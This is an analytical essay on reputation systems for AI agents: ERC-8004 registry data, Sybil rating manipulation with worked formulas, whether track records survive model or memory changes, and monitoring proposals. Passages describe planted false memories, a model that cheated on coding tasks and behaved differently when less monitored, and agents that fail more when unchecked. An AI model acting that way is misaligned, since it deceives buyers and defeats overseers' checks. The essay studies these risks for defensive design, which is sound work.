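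Even a good detector can flag many honest agents when fraud is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents are fraudulent, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the honest ones. It will flag 45 fraudulent agents and about 48 honest ones. Honest agents may well look linked to one another, because many run on the same model, use the same cloud provider and write in similar phrases.

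An operator can't easily contest such a finding if the marketplace keeps its method secret. The marketplace could allow private expert review, as Citron and Pasquale recommend for secret scoring methods, and also tell the operator which ratings it removed and which accounts it considers linked. The operator could then produce contracts or payment records to show that the clients are separate businesses. Disclosure would also show a fraudster which of its fakes the marketplace has found. That seems acceptable when the penalty is a ban or a lost deposit, but less so when the marketplace merely ignores a few suspicious ratings.

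## What happened when AI agents were given public reputation records?

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a draft Ethereum standard for public records about AI agents, intended to let agents find and choose partners outside their own organisation without having dealt with them before. Anyone can register an agent, and almost anyone can rate one. Most defences against fake identities and false ratings need an operator, such as a marketplace that checks identities or searches for linked accounts, but ERC-8004 has none. The standard came into use on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and a few days later on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base.

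The standard has three registries, each of them a program that runs on the blockchain:

- The identity registry gives every agent a number and a link to a file, in which the operator describes the agent and lists the addresses where others can reach it. The number is a token that the owner can sell, and the agent's ratings go with it.
- The reputation registry stores feedback from clients.
- The validation registry would hold independent checks of an agent's work, for example by somebody who runs the job again.

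*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no validation registry in use on the three blockchains, so buyers had only the feedback to rely on.

### What a feedback record contains

A feedback record holds the agent's number, the rater's blockchain address, a value and up to two labels, such as "quality" or "uptime". The rater can optionally link to a file with details of the task and a proof of payment. Raters can withdraw a record, although it stays visible. Anyone can attach a reply, so an operator can answer a complaint in public, but the complaint still counts towards the average.

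Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows an early record from Ethereum. On 30 January, a client gave agent 14645 a value of 80 and commented, "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry." The record doesn't include a task or payment, and a buyer can't tell from it whether the agent did anything well.

The registry's only rule about who may rate an agent is that its owner and authorised operators can't. But the program identifies them only by address, so an owner can open a second address, put a few cents in it and rate from there.

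Earlier versions of the standard were stricter. In the 2025 draft, an agent that accepted a task also authorised the client to rate it. A later text, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept this requirement and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The version in use has neither restriction. As the designers acknowledged, authorisation wouldn't have kept out fake clients, because an operator could authorise its own. It could also have let an agent avoid ratings from clients who seemed likely to complain. But it would have stopped strangers from rating agents they had never hired.

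### Who registered and who got rated

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, about 173,000 registrations and 155,000 feedback records.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
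| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

More than half of the agents on Ethereum had no file. Most on BNB Smart Chain had one, but about 49,000 agents, nearly all of them on that blockchain, used the same template for an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation". The figures of 3, 4 and 15 per cent probably overstate the share of working agents, since an operator can list a service that doesn't work.

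An empty registration isn't necessarily a sign of fraud. Operators may want to reserve a number before their agent is ready, and some platforms register agents in bulk for their users. An account associated with one platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 agent tokens on Base and transferred nearly all of them to different addresses.

Many of these empty registrations had ratings, which is harder to explain. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a registration file, so a client couldn't have learned from the registry what they did or how to reach them. Across the three blockchains, only about 15 per cent of rated agents had a valid file that listed a service.

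### Four conditions for a usable score

The registry met none of the four conditions that Xiong and colleagues say a score must meet before a buyer can rely on it. Those conditions are that the ratings measure the same thing, a few raters cannot swing the result, each rating comes from a real transaction, and manipulation costs more than it earns.

The ratings don't measure the same thing because raters can use any label and almost any number. Values labelled "revenues" on Base had a median of about 1,660, while all 2,946 values labelled "trade" were 0. Even values with the same label can be on different scales. On Ethereum, the middle half of the values labelled "review" ranged from 4 to 86, apparently because some raters scored out of 5 and others out of 100, so a 4 could mean very good or terrible.

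Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, scores on the two blockchains were also practically uncorrelated (0.05). This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks, because nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which left few differences to compare.

A few raters can swing the result because the registry's summary function takes a plain average. If an agent has n ratings that average m, one more rating can move the average to any target t, provided that its value is

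(n + 1) × t − n × m

The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings, averaging 99.9. The registry would accept a single rating of about −155,000, which would reduce that average to zero.

Limiting values to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but an attacker could still add several top ratings. After k ratings of 100, the average is (n × m + 100 × k) / (n + k). Setting this equal to the target and solving for k gives the number of top ratings needed:

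k = n × (t − m) / (100 − t), rounded up

An agent with two ratings averaging 85 needs one more rating of 100, the top score, to reach 90. If C's clients had entered 100 for each of its 18 good jobs and 0 for its 2 bad ones, C would average 90 and need 20 top ratings to reach 95. Most agents on the registry had so few ratings that their averages were much easier to raise than C's. Among ratings that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent on each blockchain needed one top rating to reach 90, and between 68 and 88 per cent of agents needed five or fewer.

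At least 98.7 per cent of the feedback on each blockchain included neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task as evidence of real dealings. Raters may just not have added this evidence, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether the raters on Base had ever sent the kind of payment used by x402, the usual protocol for programs to pay automatically for web services. Only 6.2 per cent had, and they wrote 5.1 per cent of the feedback. The others could have paid another way or rated a free service.

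Manipulation is also cheap, because the rater pays only a transaction fee. The median fee is $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. The median agent needed one top rating to reach 90, so these are also the median costs of reaching that score. The nine false complaints needed to bring B below the buyer's threshold would cost about 50 cents on Ethereum and less than 3 cents on Base.

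To estimate how much money was at stake, the researchers added up the x402 payments on Base that they could trace to particular agents. Among agents with any such payments, the median total received was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. The median is 259 times the cost of changing a score. This comparison is rough, because an agent's past income isn't the amount someone could gain by cheating. Xiong and colleagues also don't establish whether false ratings have cost anyone money, and their data don't show how many buyers look at the scores.

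### Raters with the same source of money

A new address can't pay the fee for a rating until somebody sends it money. The researchers found the first payment into each rater's address and followed the chain of funders back to its origin. They flagged raters whose chains led to the same origin and recalculated the scores without them.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters flagged as linked | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
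| Feedback from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A shared source of money indicates coordination but doesn't prove it. A company might pay the fees for all its customers, and strangers who withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange would also share a first funder. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that are programs on the blockchain, but they don't describe doing the same for exchanges.

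On Base, the method flagged 92.6 per cent of ratings with proof of payment, the same share as for ratings without any evidence. The researchers conclude that a declared proof doesn't show whether a rating is genuine, because a rater can enter anything. Yet most of these proofs referred to payments that the researchers could find on the blockchain, nearly all made to a single marketplace's escrow account. The raters may have copied the payment references or hired their own agents. They may also have been real customers whose money came from a common source, in which case the method flagged honest ratings.

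The behaviour of some groups of raters is much stronger evidence of coordination. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 addresses with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings about 312 agents, roughly three quarters of all feedback there. On Base, one operator used a program to fund 80 addresses. Each gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 were never active again.

The purpose of the coordination is less clear. The group on BNB Smart Chain mostly gave values of 70, which is not especially high. For agents rated by both flagged and unflagged raters, removing the flagged ratings typically lowered the score by 11 points on Ethereum, but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changed it on Base. Some of this activity may have been automated testing, or an attempt to make the registry look busy. The best evidence of deliberate inflation comes from agents on Ethereum that listed a service,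 which are also the agents a buyer could most plausibly hire. Removing the flagged ratings typically lowered their scores by about 16 points.

If one operator controls 20 addresses, the ratings from those addresses amount to one opinion, even if it is honest, so the buyer doesn't have to determine the operator's motive.

### Other counts, and later ones

Two smaller studies found very sparse records, though neither investigated who funded whom. In *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026) analysed the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, using data up to 9 April. Only 67 listed a service, and only 628 had any feedback. One address wrote 645 of the 980 ratings, and only 18 agents had ratings from more than one client.

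The 67 agents are 0.7 per cent of the sample, well below the 3 per cent that Xiong and colleagues found for Ethereum. Much of the difference is probably due to when the agents in each sample registered. More than 13,000 agents registered on launch day, so the first 10,000 came largely from that day, while the larger study also covered agents that joined in the following months.

*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a study OB-David posted on an Ethereum research forum, extended the count to 9 June. About 95 per cent of agents on Ethereum had no rater. Of the rest, roughly nine in ten had exactly one, and only 35 agents had more than four. Registered agents rarely rated each other, and most ratings came from ordinary addresses, which may belong to people or to unregistered software. OB-David and others on the forum pointed out that agents may also judge each other in private,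 which a public registry can't show.

A single good rating is weak evidence, even if it is honest. Under the beta formula, it gives an agent a score of 0.67, far below the buyer's threshold of 0.90.

The August totals in *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) were much larger, at 386,665 registered agents and 527,270 feedback records on 26 blockchains, with 79 per cent of the feedback on Base. These figures don't reliably show growth since May, because the two studies must have counted differently. The later study found only 11,705 records on BNB Smart Chain, where the earlier one had found 29,444, and raters can't delete feedback. The later totals also don't show how many ratings came from linked raters.

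The rules had not obviously improved by autumn. *SoK* (2026), an October survey of the infrastructure for trade between agents, still lists ERC-8004 as a draft and notes that evidence of completed work is optional.

### Scoring as somebody else's job

The designers, De Rossi and colleagues, expected scoring to happen mostly outside the blockchain, in specialised services that would compete to interpret the same public records. They never presented the plain average as a trust score. The later text warns that fake identities can distort a summary of all ratings, and says that services are expected to emerge to judge the raters. In the version in use, anyone who asks the registry for a summary must specify which raters to count. Quicknode already scores agents with its own formula in its online directory, and a project called Helixa scores agents on Base from 0 to 100.

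There is a good case for this division of work, because buyers want different things from an agent. Cheng and Friedman also showed that a score that treats all raters alike can be manipulated with fake identities. A buyer avoids that problem if it counts only ratings from raters it knows.

But these services have to start from the same feedback. If a service ignored linked raters, it would have no ratings for 87 per cent of the rated agents on Base. On Ethereum, 84 per cent of rated agents would keep at least one rating, though usually only one or a few. If the service counted linked raters in full, it would reproduce their ratings unchecked.

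### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to the standard:

- Define a test for whether a registration leads to a working agent, and hide the others from searches.
- Give each label a fixed unit and range, and reject values outside it.
- Replace the average with a median or a similar measure, and limit how much each rater counts. One rater on Base had rated the same agent up to 1,181 times.
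- Require every rating to refer to a payment or task that others can verify, or at least show ratings with and without evidence separately.
- Make influence more expensive as the stakes rise, through deposits or by giving more weight to raters who have paid more.
- Treat addresses with the same funder as one rater, and extend the ban on rating oneself to the owner's whole group.

They haven't built or tested this combination. Fixing the scales looks like the easiest improvement, since it would barely burden honest raters. Using the median would help little for now, because an agent with only one rating has that rating as its median. The rule about funders would work until operators learned to fund each address from a different source, and it could exclude honest customers of a large exchange.

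Requiring payment would deter casual fakes, but payments between agents are tiny. Jin and colleagues found that x402 payments on Base averaged $0.055, so operators could easily afford to hire their own agents through fake clients. Making ratings more expensive would also deter honest clients. On Ethereum, the fee for a rating is already as high as that average payment, and the client gets nothing in return.

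*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng et al., 2026) avoids this problem by ignoring ratings and using only payments. It starts from the sellers a buyer already pays, finds other buyers who pay the same sellers, and looks at where else those buyers spend their money. As in Bazaar, an attacker gains nothing by moving money only among its own addresses. It also has to spend money it can't recover with a seller the buyer already uses.

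The test of the method covered 813 buyers and used data on 66 million x402 payments from March to August 2026. The best version's top-ranked seller was the one the buyer chose next for 23.6 per cent of buyers, compared with 3.7 per cent for a ranking by number of customers. Manipulating the ranking would have cost an attacker 20 per cent of what those buyers had spent, compared with 0.9 per cent under a common method that counts shared customers.

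The protection is modest in dollar terms. The 66 million payments totalled $6.1 million from about 163,000 buyers, or about $37 per buyer, and 20 per cent of that is about $7. The method also assumes that the attacker doesn't own any of the sellers that the buyer already pays. Its test of success is whether it predicts what buyers choose, which may differ from what serves them well. If a client pays for a useless answer and never comes back, the payment still counts in the seller's favour.

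## Does a track record still apply after an agent's model, prompt or memory changes?

B's ratings are attached to B's name, but buyers hire whatever is running under that name today. B's operator could replace the language model, rewrite the instructions, add a tool or clear the memory, and buyers would still see 98 good jobs out of 100. The model, instructions, tools and memory make up the agent's configuration, which determines how it behaves.

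Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) conclude in *Dissociative Identity* that reputation cannot work for language-model agents. They compare rating an agent to giving a credit score to somebody with dissociative identity disorder, in which distinct personalities, with gaps in memory between them, share one body. In both cases, the score belongs to one name, but very different characters may act under it.

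### The argument

1. Reputation is a feedback loop. Others observe an agent's conduct, turn it into a score and give the agent more or less work. The prospect of losing work keeps the conduct good.
2. The loop needs a lasting subject whose past predicts its future and who minds being punished.
3. A language-model agent is not such a subject. Its parts are replaceable one by one, its persona (the character it presents) depends on instructions that anyone running it can rewrite, its memory is a separate file, and copies cost almost nothing.
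4. A score therefore describes a label and says little about whatever will do the next job. Buyers who rely on it will trust the wrong agents.

The second step condenses eight preconditions, which fall into three groups.

| What reputation needs | Preconditions | Why agents fall short, according to Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting subject | The identity persists; a new one is expensive; the same parties meet repeatedly | Operators can swap parts under one name or get a new name almost free |
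| An informative past | Past behaviour predicts future behaviour; others can observe it; both sides remember it | Behaviour shifts with the model, persona and context, and operators can erase memory |
| Effective sanctions | Losing reputation hurts; others learn from seeing it happen | Punishment leaves the model unchanged, and other agents learn nothing from it |

Hu and colleagues describe three ways to launder a reputation. An operator can change an agent's configuration and keep its name, which happens routinely when a cloud provider updates a model without notice. The operator can also discard a damaged name and start a fresh copy, which is called whitewashing. Or someone can query a trusted agent often enough to train an imitation, then modify the imitation.

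The copy gains less from this than an operator who swaps the configuration. It has no ratings of its own, so its beta score is 0.50, and it benefits only if buyers credit it for resembling the original.

### Prediction without punishment

The second step of the argument combines two uses of reputation. Reputation can discipline an agent, which requires someone who cares about losing a good one. It can also predict how the agent will perform on its next job, which requires only that its behaviour stay fairly stable. For example, a car model's breakdown record is useful to buyers even though a bad record can't deter the car from breaking down.

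Hu and colleagues partly accept this. They say reputation cannot be a basis for trusting an agent's commitments but can still support predictions about statistical regularities, though less reliably. Those predictions may still be good enough for a buyer, depending on how much the agent's behaviour changes.

A track record misleads only if the agent's success rate has changed. Those who say agents lack a stable identity cite *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) as their strongest evidence. It argues that the same query can produce different answers and that small changes in wording can make an agent inconsistent. An agent whose answers vary in this way can still have a stable success rate. B, for example, may fail to clean a list today that it would clean correctly tomorrow, and still do 97 jobs in 100 well.

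Hu and colleagues also object that the beta formula assumes a fixed chance of success. The basic version does, but Jøsang and Ismail added a forgetting factor because agents change.

### How much does behaviour change?

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing only the model. They gave three models the same persona of an assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable, and the same memories of resisting pressure to cut corners on three occasions. Each model then faced 96 multiple-choice problems from 12 regulated fields, with questions such as whether to skip a required step because a manager was in a hurry. After the model chose, they pushed back, and a separate model judged whether the final choice followed the rules.

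| Model | Final choices that followed the rules | Effect of the persona and memories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.1% | +5.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.5% | +1.2 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.8% | −0.2 points |

Running the same model again changed its result by less than one point. Switching between Gemma and GLM changed it by 3.3 points, and switching between Gemma and DeepSeek changed it by 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant, though the second only just. GLM and DeepSeek differed by 0.7 points, no more than chance would produce. The persona and memories had a clear effect only on Gemma, so the same instructions can affect one model a lot and another hardly at all.

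This is evidence against the claim that a record has no predictive value once the model has changed. If B's success rate fell from 97.1 to 93.8 per cent, a buyer who requires 90 per cent would still be right to hire it, but one who requires 95 per cent would not. B's failure rate would have more than doubled. By the usual statistical standards, buyers would need about 600 jobs with each model to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

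Asking the agent whether it will follow the rules wouldn't help, because every model in every run promised strong or absolute commitment to them before seeing any problem. Kang and colleagues also told the agent that its infrastructure had been updated but its values remained the same, which made no significant difference.

The test covered three capable models and one kind of decision. An operator who switched to a much cheaper model, or told the agent to favour a particular supplier, could change the agent's behaviour far more.

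Changing an agent's model can change how well its memory works, even if nobody edits the memory. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which stored facts from 48 invented histories and then answered questions from each other's stores. With free-form notes, accuracy rose by 9.9 points in one direction of the swap and fell by 13.3 in the other. When both models had to store facts in the same fixed format, the swap made almost no difference. The study's planned test for an average loss across both directions found none large enough to meet its threshold, so the risk depends on which model replaces which.

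An outsider may also be able to change an agent's memory. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that used only ordinary queries to plant false memories in agents, with 98 per cent success. In that case the operator may not know that the configuration has changed.

### Who minds losing the work?

A language model's weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Hu and colleagues imagine telling an agent that it has been in jail for misconduct. The agent may write that it is sorry, but the lesson is lost when the conversation ends unless someone saves it. They conclude that punishment can't deter or reform such an agent.

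That may well be true of the model, but B's operator chooses the model, writes the instructions and loses the income if buyers leave. The earlier calculations about cashing in depended only on that income. The operator can also learn from seeing another operator lose its customers, even if no agent learns from it.

Firms also keep their reputations while their parts change. A restaurant may replace its chef, its suppliers and eventually its whole staff, and diners still have some reason to rely on its name, because its owners choose the replacements and will lose money if they choose badly. Hu and colleagues answer this comparison by arguing that a company's reputation ultimately rests on human beings, such as shareholders who lose wealth and executives who face prosecution. Their argument explains who bears the sanction and supports attaching an agent's reputation to its operator, but it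 doesn't show that a record becomes useless when parts change.

The comparison with psychiatric cases supports the same conclusion. One legal approach that Hu and colleagues review holds the whole body accountable, whichever personality acted. They stress that agents have no body, but an operator could be held accountable instead because it persists when the agent's model, prompt or memory changes.

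Their more serious reply is that the operator may be hard to find or may not exist. They distinguish three levels:

- Today's commercial services have identifiable operators who can bear the consequences.
- In long chains of delegation, a person may take the blame for decisions that they barely understood or controlled.
- Some agents have no accountable operator at all, for example because another agent created them or their owner abandoned them while they were still running.

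Hu and colleagues expect the second and third levels to become more common. They point to agents on blockchains that already control their own funds and create new agents.

Their objection to sanctions is strong for the third level. A buyer can still use the record to predict, but it cannot assume that anyone will mind losing future work. It could demand a deposit, which, unlike a bad rating, can compensate the buyer even if it deters nobody. Or, when the possible loss is large, it could refuse to deal with agents that have no accountable operator.

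An operator can be accountable without being publicly known. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes tying each agent to a government-verified legal identity and disclosing that identity only through a judicial procedure. Buyers could then deal with a pseudonymous operator and still have someone to pursue. The scheme requires courts that work across borders and a government that does not abuse the link between agent and identity.

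Hu and colleagues also see promise in "algorithmic corporations", proposed by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. Humans would own these corporations and AI systems would run them. Such a corporation could own property, make contracts and be sued. Because it would have something to lose, its reputation could give it a reason to behave well as well as help others predict its behavior.

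### What the theorems establish

Hu and colleagues support their case with two formal results, and they state both too strongly in places.

Cheng and Friedman's theorem rules out only symmetric Sybil-proof reputation functions, so it doesn't apply to a buyer who measures trust outwards from partners it already knows. Hu and colleagues write that no Sybil-proof reputation function can exist for agents, although they mention the theorem's restriction to symmetric functions elsewhere in the paper.

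*Dissociative Identity* also says Friedman and Resnick proved that cooperation "collapses" when names are free. But in their model, most cooperation survives, though newcomers have to accept worse treatment at first. Another passage describes the result correctly, as a limit on how much better any arrangement can do than one that treats newcomers this way.

Copying agents makes whitewashing easy, but it can also make track records more informative. If a thousand agents run exactly the same configuration, a failure by one is evidence about all of them, much more than a surgeon's mistakes are evidence about her colleagues. A marketplace could then warn the buyers of the other 999 agents.

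### Tying a record to a configuration

To use records this way, a marketplace has to know which configuration did each job. It can store each rating with a hash of the agent's model version, instructions and tools. If any of the three changes, the hash changes too.

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, gives each agent a certificate that names its model version and contains a hash of its tools. If an agent certified to write and test code then acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace, the hash no longer matches, and the agent loses access until a person or organisation authorises the new set of tools. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) instead treats the agent's program file as its identity and ties it to the operator, but Zhou points out that this file can stay the same while the agent picks up new tools. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) derives the model's weights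 from the agent's cryptographic key, which ties the two together.

A hash shows that something changed but not whether the change matters, because fixing a typo in the instructions alters it as completely as replacing the model does. It may also miss changes on other companies' computers. For tools whose code isn't public, Zhou's certificate covers only a description, such as the name and version, so a tool's owner could change the code without changing the hash. An operator can also report the hash of one configuration and run another, unless hardware attestation rules this out.

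Memory is the hardest part of an agent to tie to its track record. Hu and colleagues want any change to an agent's model, prompt, tools or memory to trigger a new evaluation and reset its reputation. But an agent that remembers its clients changes its memory with every job, so its record would never contain more than one job. They acknowledge that how fine-grained the link between reputation and these components should be is an open question. Zhou exempts memory, which keeps the record usable, but planted memories would go undetected.

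One compromise is to let the buyer decide which changes matter. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026), a scheme for recording what agents agree to when they use each other's services, lets an agreement expire after a new version, a change in capabilities or any change. A reputation system could offer the same settings. A buyer with a trivial job might ignore new versions, while a hospital might want to know about every change.

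### How much of the old record should count?

If B loses its record at every change, it needs nine good jobs in a row before its beta score exceeds 0.90 again. If its operator updates it after every five jobs, the score cannot exceed 6/7, or about 0.86, however good the agent is. Operators would then have a reason to postpone security fixes or hide them.

If B always keeps its full record, its score can describe a configuration it no longer uses. Suppose the new configuration does only 70 per cent of jobs well. The table shows the average results if the marketplace keeps different shares of the old 98 good jobs and 2 bad ones.

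| Share of the old record kept | Score just after the change | New jobs before the score falls to 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.97 | 36 |
| Half | 0.96 | 16 |
| One fifth | 0.94 | 4 |
| None | 0.50 | Already below |

If a buyer gains 10 from a good job and loses 90 from a bad one, each job done with the worse configuration costs the buyer 20 on average. Keeping the whole record would cost buyers about 720 before the score fell low enough for them to stop hiring B. Keeping a fifth of it would cost them about 80, and B could still find work immediately if the update was harmless.

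A buyer can do better by reasoning about the update directly. Suppose one update in ten is harmful and reduces the success rate from 97 to 70 per cent, while the others change nothing. Just after an update, the chance of a good job is

0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.943

If the first job then fails, the probability that the update was harmful rises from 10 to 53 per cent:

(0.1 × 0.30) ÷ (0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.03) = 0.53

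The chance that the next job goes well is now 0.83, so the buyer should stop. The ordinary beta score would have fallen only from 0.97 to 0.96. If the first five jobs succeed instead, the estimate recovers to 0.96. One failure straight after an update is much more informative than one in the middle of a long, stable record, which is a good reason to publish update dates next to the ratings.

### The operator's record and the model's

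It would be natural to base the assumed rate of harmful updates, here one in ten, on the operator's own history. If an operator has made ten updates and none did any harm, the beta formula puts the chance that the next one is harmful at 1/12, or about 8 per cent. Using this history would give operators a reason to test new versions before releasing them. It would also give buyers a starting score for a brand-new agent, based on the operator's other agents.

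Such a score should not carry over when an agent is sold, because the new owner may have different aims. In Sine's example, a supplier buys the agent that evaluates suppliers. A change of owner should therefore reduce the score at least as much as a change of model does. Operator scores also favour companies with many agents, and they can hide one bad agent among fifty good ones.

Another option is to score the model version across all the agents that use it. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, looked for habits that belong to a model and persist when the task and surrounding software change. They collected 345,667 records of agents at work and analysed a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models. Of 318 measures of how agents acted and wrote, 79 were stable within a task, were consistent across tasks and differed enough between models to count as habits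 of the model. One group of these measured how consistently a model states a plan before acting, and models that scored higher on it tended to succeed more often.

These results support keeping some of the record when only the task or the surrounding software changes. They also support giving it less weight when the model is new, because the profiles shifted between generations. But most of the 79 measures concern style, such as the use of "we" and "please", and none measures honesty. The models' answers to personality questionnaires were almost unrelated to how they behaved, and self-description was also a poor guide in the experiment by Kang and colleagues.

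A score for the underlying model can't replace a score for the agent itself. According to a 2025 index that Hu and colleagues cite, most agent products rely on three model families, so many competing agents would get nearly the same score. Someone running an altered copy of a trusted model could also claim that model's score, unless attestation shows which model is running.

### Checks after a change

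Old ratings can also count for less over time, which works even if nobody reports a change. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes a service called Cairn, in which a rating loses half its weight every three days. Cairn also pulls scores based on little evidence towards 0.5.

The drawback is that agents must keep working to keep their scores. An agent that does one flawless job a day never accumulates more than about 4.9 jobs' worth of remembered evidence, which limits its Cairn score to about 0.72. It would need to do around five jobs a day to exceed 0.90. An agent's record also fades at the same rate whether the agent has gone a year without changes or got a new model yesterday.

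Within the period simulated, Cairn's scoring caught 95 per cent of agents that worked well for a while and then always failed. However, catching bad agents depended on other agents continuing to use them. The system's accuracy score for identifying liars was 1.00 out of 1 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured those with higher scores. It fell to 0.07 when agents dealt only with partners above a minimum score, because agents below the minimum got no more work and so no new ratings.

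A buyer who follows the threshold rule strictly would add to this problem. Chard and colleagues don't say who should pay for the extra tests, but a marketplace is better placed to pay than a single buyer, since every buyer benefits. The marketplace could send small jobs with known answers to agents that have recently changed or have low scores.

Zhou gives a formula for how much such spot checks establish. If a share ε of an agent's outputs differed from what its declared configuration would produce, the chance that n random checks would all miss this is (1 − ε)^n. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives

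ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ten clean checks therefore rule out only a share above 26 per cent, and 100 rule out a share above 3 per cent. The marketplace needs about 300 to rule out a share above 1 per cent, and it has to start again after another change. Zhou's checks run the same input through the same model, which suits some models better than others. In a comparison of nine models, the least consistent varied 5.8 times as much as the most consistent.

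### Conduct that depends on being watched

Spot checks rely on an agent treating a check like any other job. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks appeared well behaved in standard tests but acted differently where there was less monitoring. Such behavior is a more serious problem for reputation than an ordinary update, because the configuration and its hash can stay the same.

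Suppose B fails at 2 per cent of jobs when it expects someone to check the result and at 20 per cent when it doesn't. If its ratings all come from jobs it expected to be checked, they will show a success rate of 98 per cent. A buyer whose job B doesn't expect to be checked should expect 80 per cent. More ratings of the same kind would make the buyer more confident in the wrong figure.

Ratings from real clients have an advantage over laboratory tests because they come from the work that buyers care about. But they cover only what clients can see, which rarely includes a leak. A marketplace could check for leaks better by planting invented customers in some lists, provided that B can't tell them from real ones.

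Hu and colleagues go further and say that an agent's deception is indistinguishable from genuine cooperation. If that were always true, it would also weaken the monitoring they recommend, because a monitor, like a client, would see only good behaviour until the harm was done.

### Constraints instead of reputation

Hu and colleagues propose an alternative with three parts. The first links an agent's identity to its configuration. The second continuously monitors the agent, comparing its actions with its declared purpose and looking for sudden changes in behaviour. The third automatically restricts or stops the agent when it deviates. Hu and colleagues want researchers to ask which constraints would make reputation unnecessary.

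For some risks this is clearly the better approach, because it doesn't depend on B's past. If the buyer removes the names from its list, B can't leak them, whatever model it runs and whether or not it thinks anyone is watching. A spending cap or a block on outgoing messages works in the same way.

Constraints are less useful for judging quality. A program can stop an agent from emailing a file, but it can't easily check whether the agent merged the right duplicates, and it doesn't help the buyer choose between B and C. Some jobs also require the access that creates the risk, such as when B has to contact the customers on the list.

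Monitoring has drawbacks too. A monitor that looks for leaked customer details has to inspect outgoing data, and those details belong to people with privacy interests. This weakens Hu and colleagues' answer to worries about surveillance, which is that agents have no relevant privacy interests and that the monitor would check compliance, not the content of people's interactions. The buyer also has to trust whoever runs the monitor.

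The two approaches are compatible, and the proposal combines them in places. A monitor can recognise a sudden change only by comparing an agent with its own past, which requires a record of conduct. Resetting an agent's reputation after its configuration changes makes sense only if that reputation was worth something before. In 2025, two of the proposal's three authors, Hu and Rong, had already recommended combining such mechanisms.

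Hu and colleagues haven't built or tested their alternative, and they say the interactions between its parts are unexplored. They are more convincing when they warn that a high score can give buyers false confidence and shift blame from an operator to a number that nobody answers for. A marketplace could reduce both risks by showing the operator's name and the date of the last update beside the score. B's buyer could reasonably start by removing the names if the job allows it, then look up what has changed since most of the hundred jobs, and only then compare B's score with C's.
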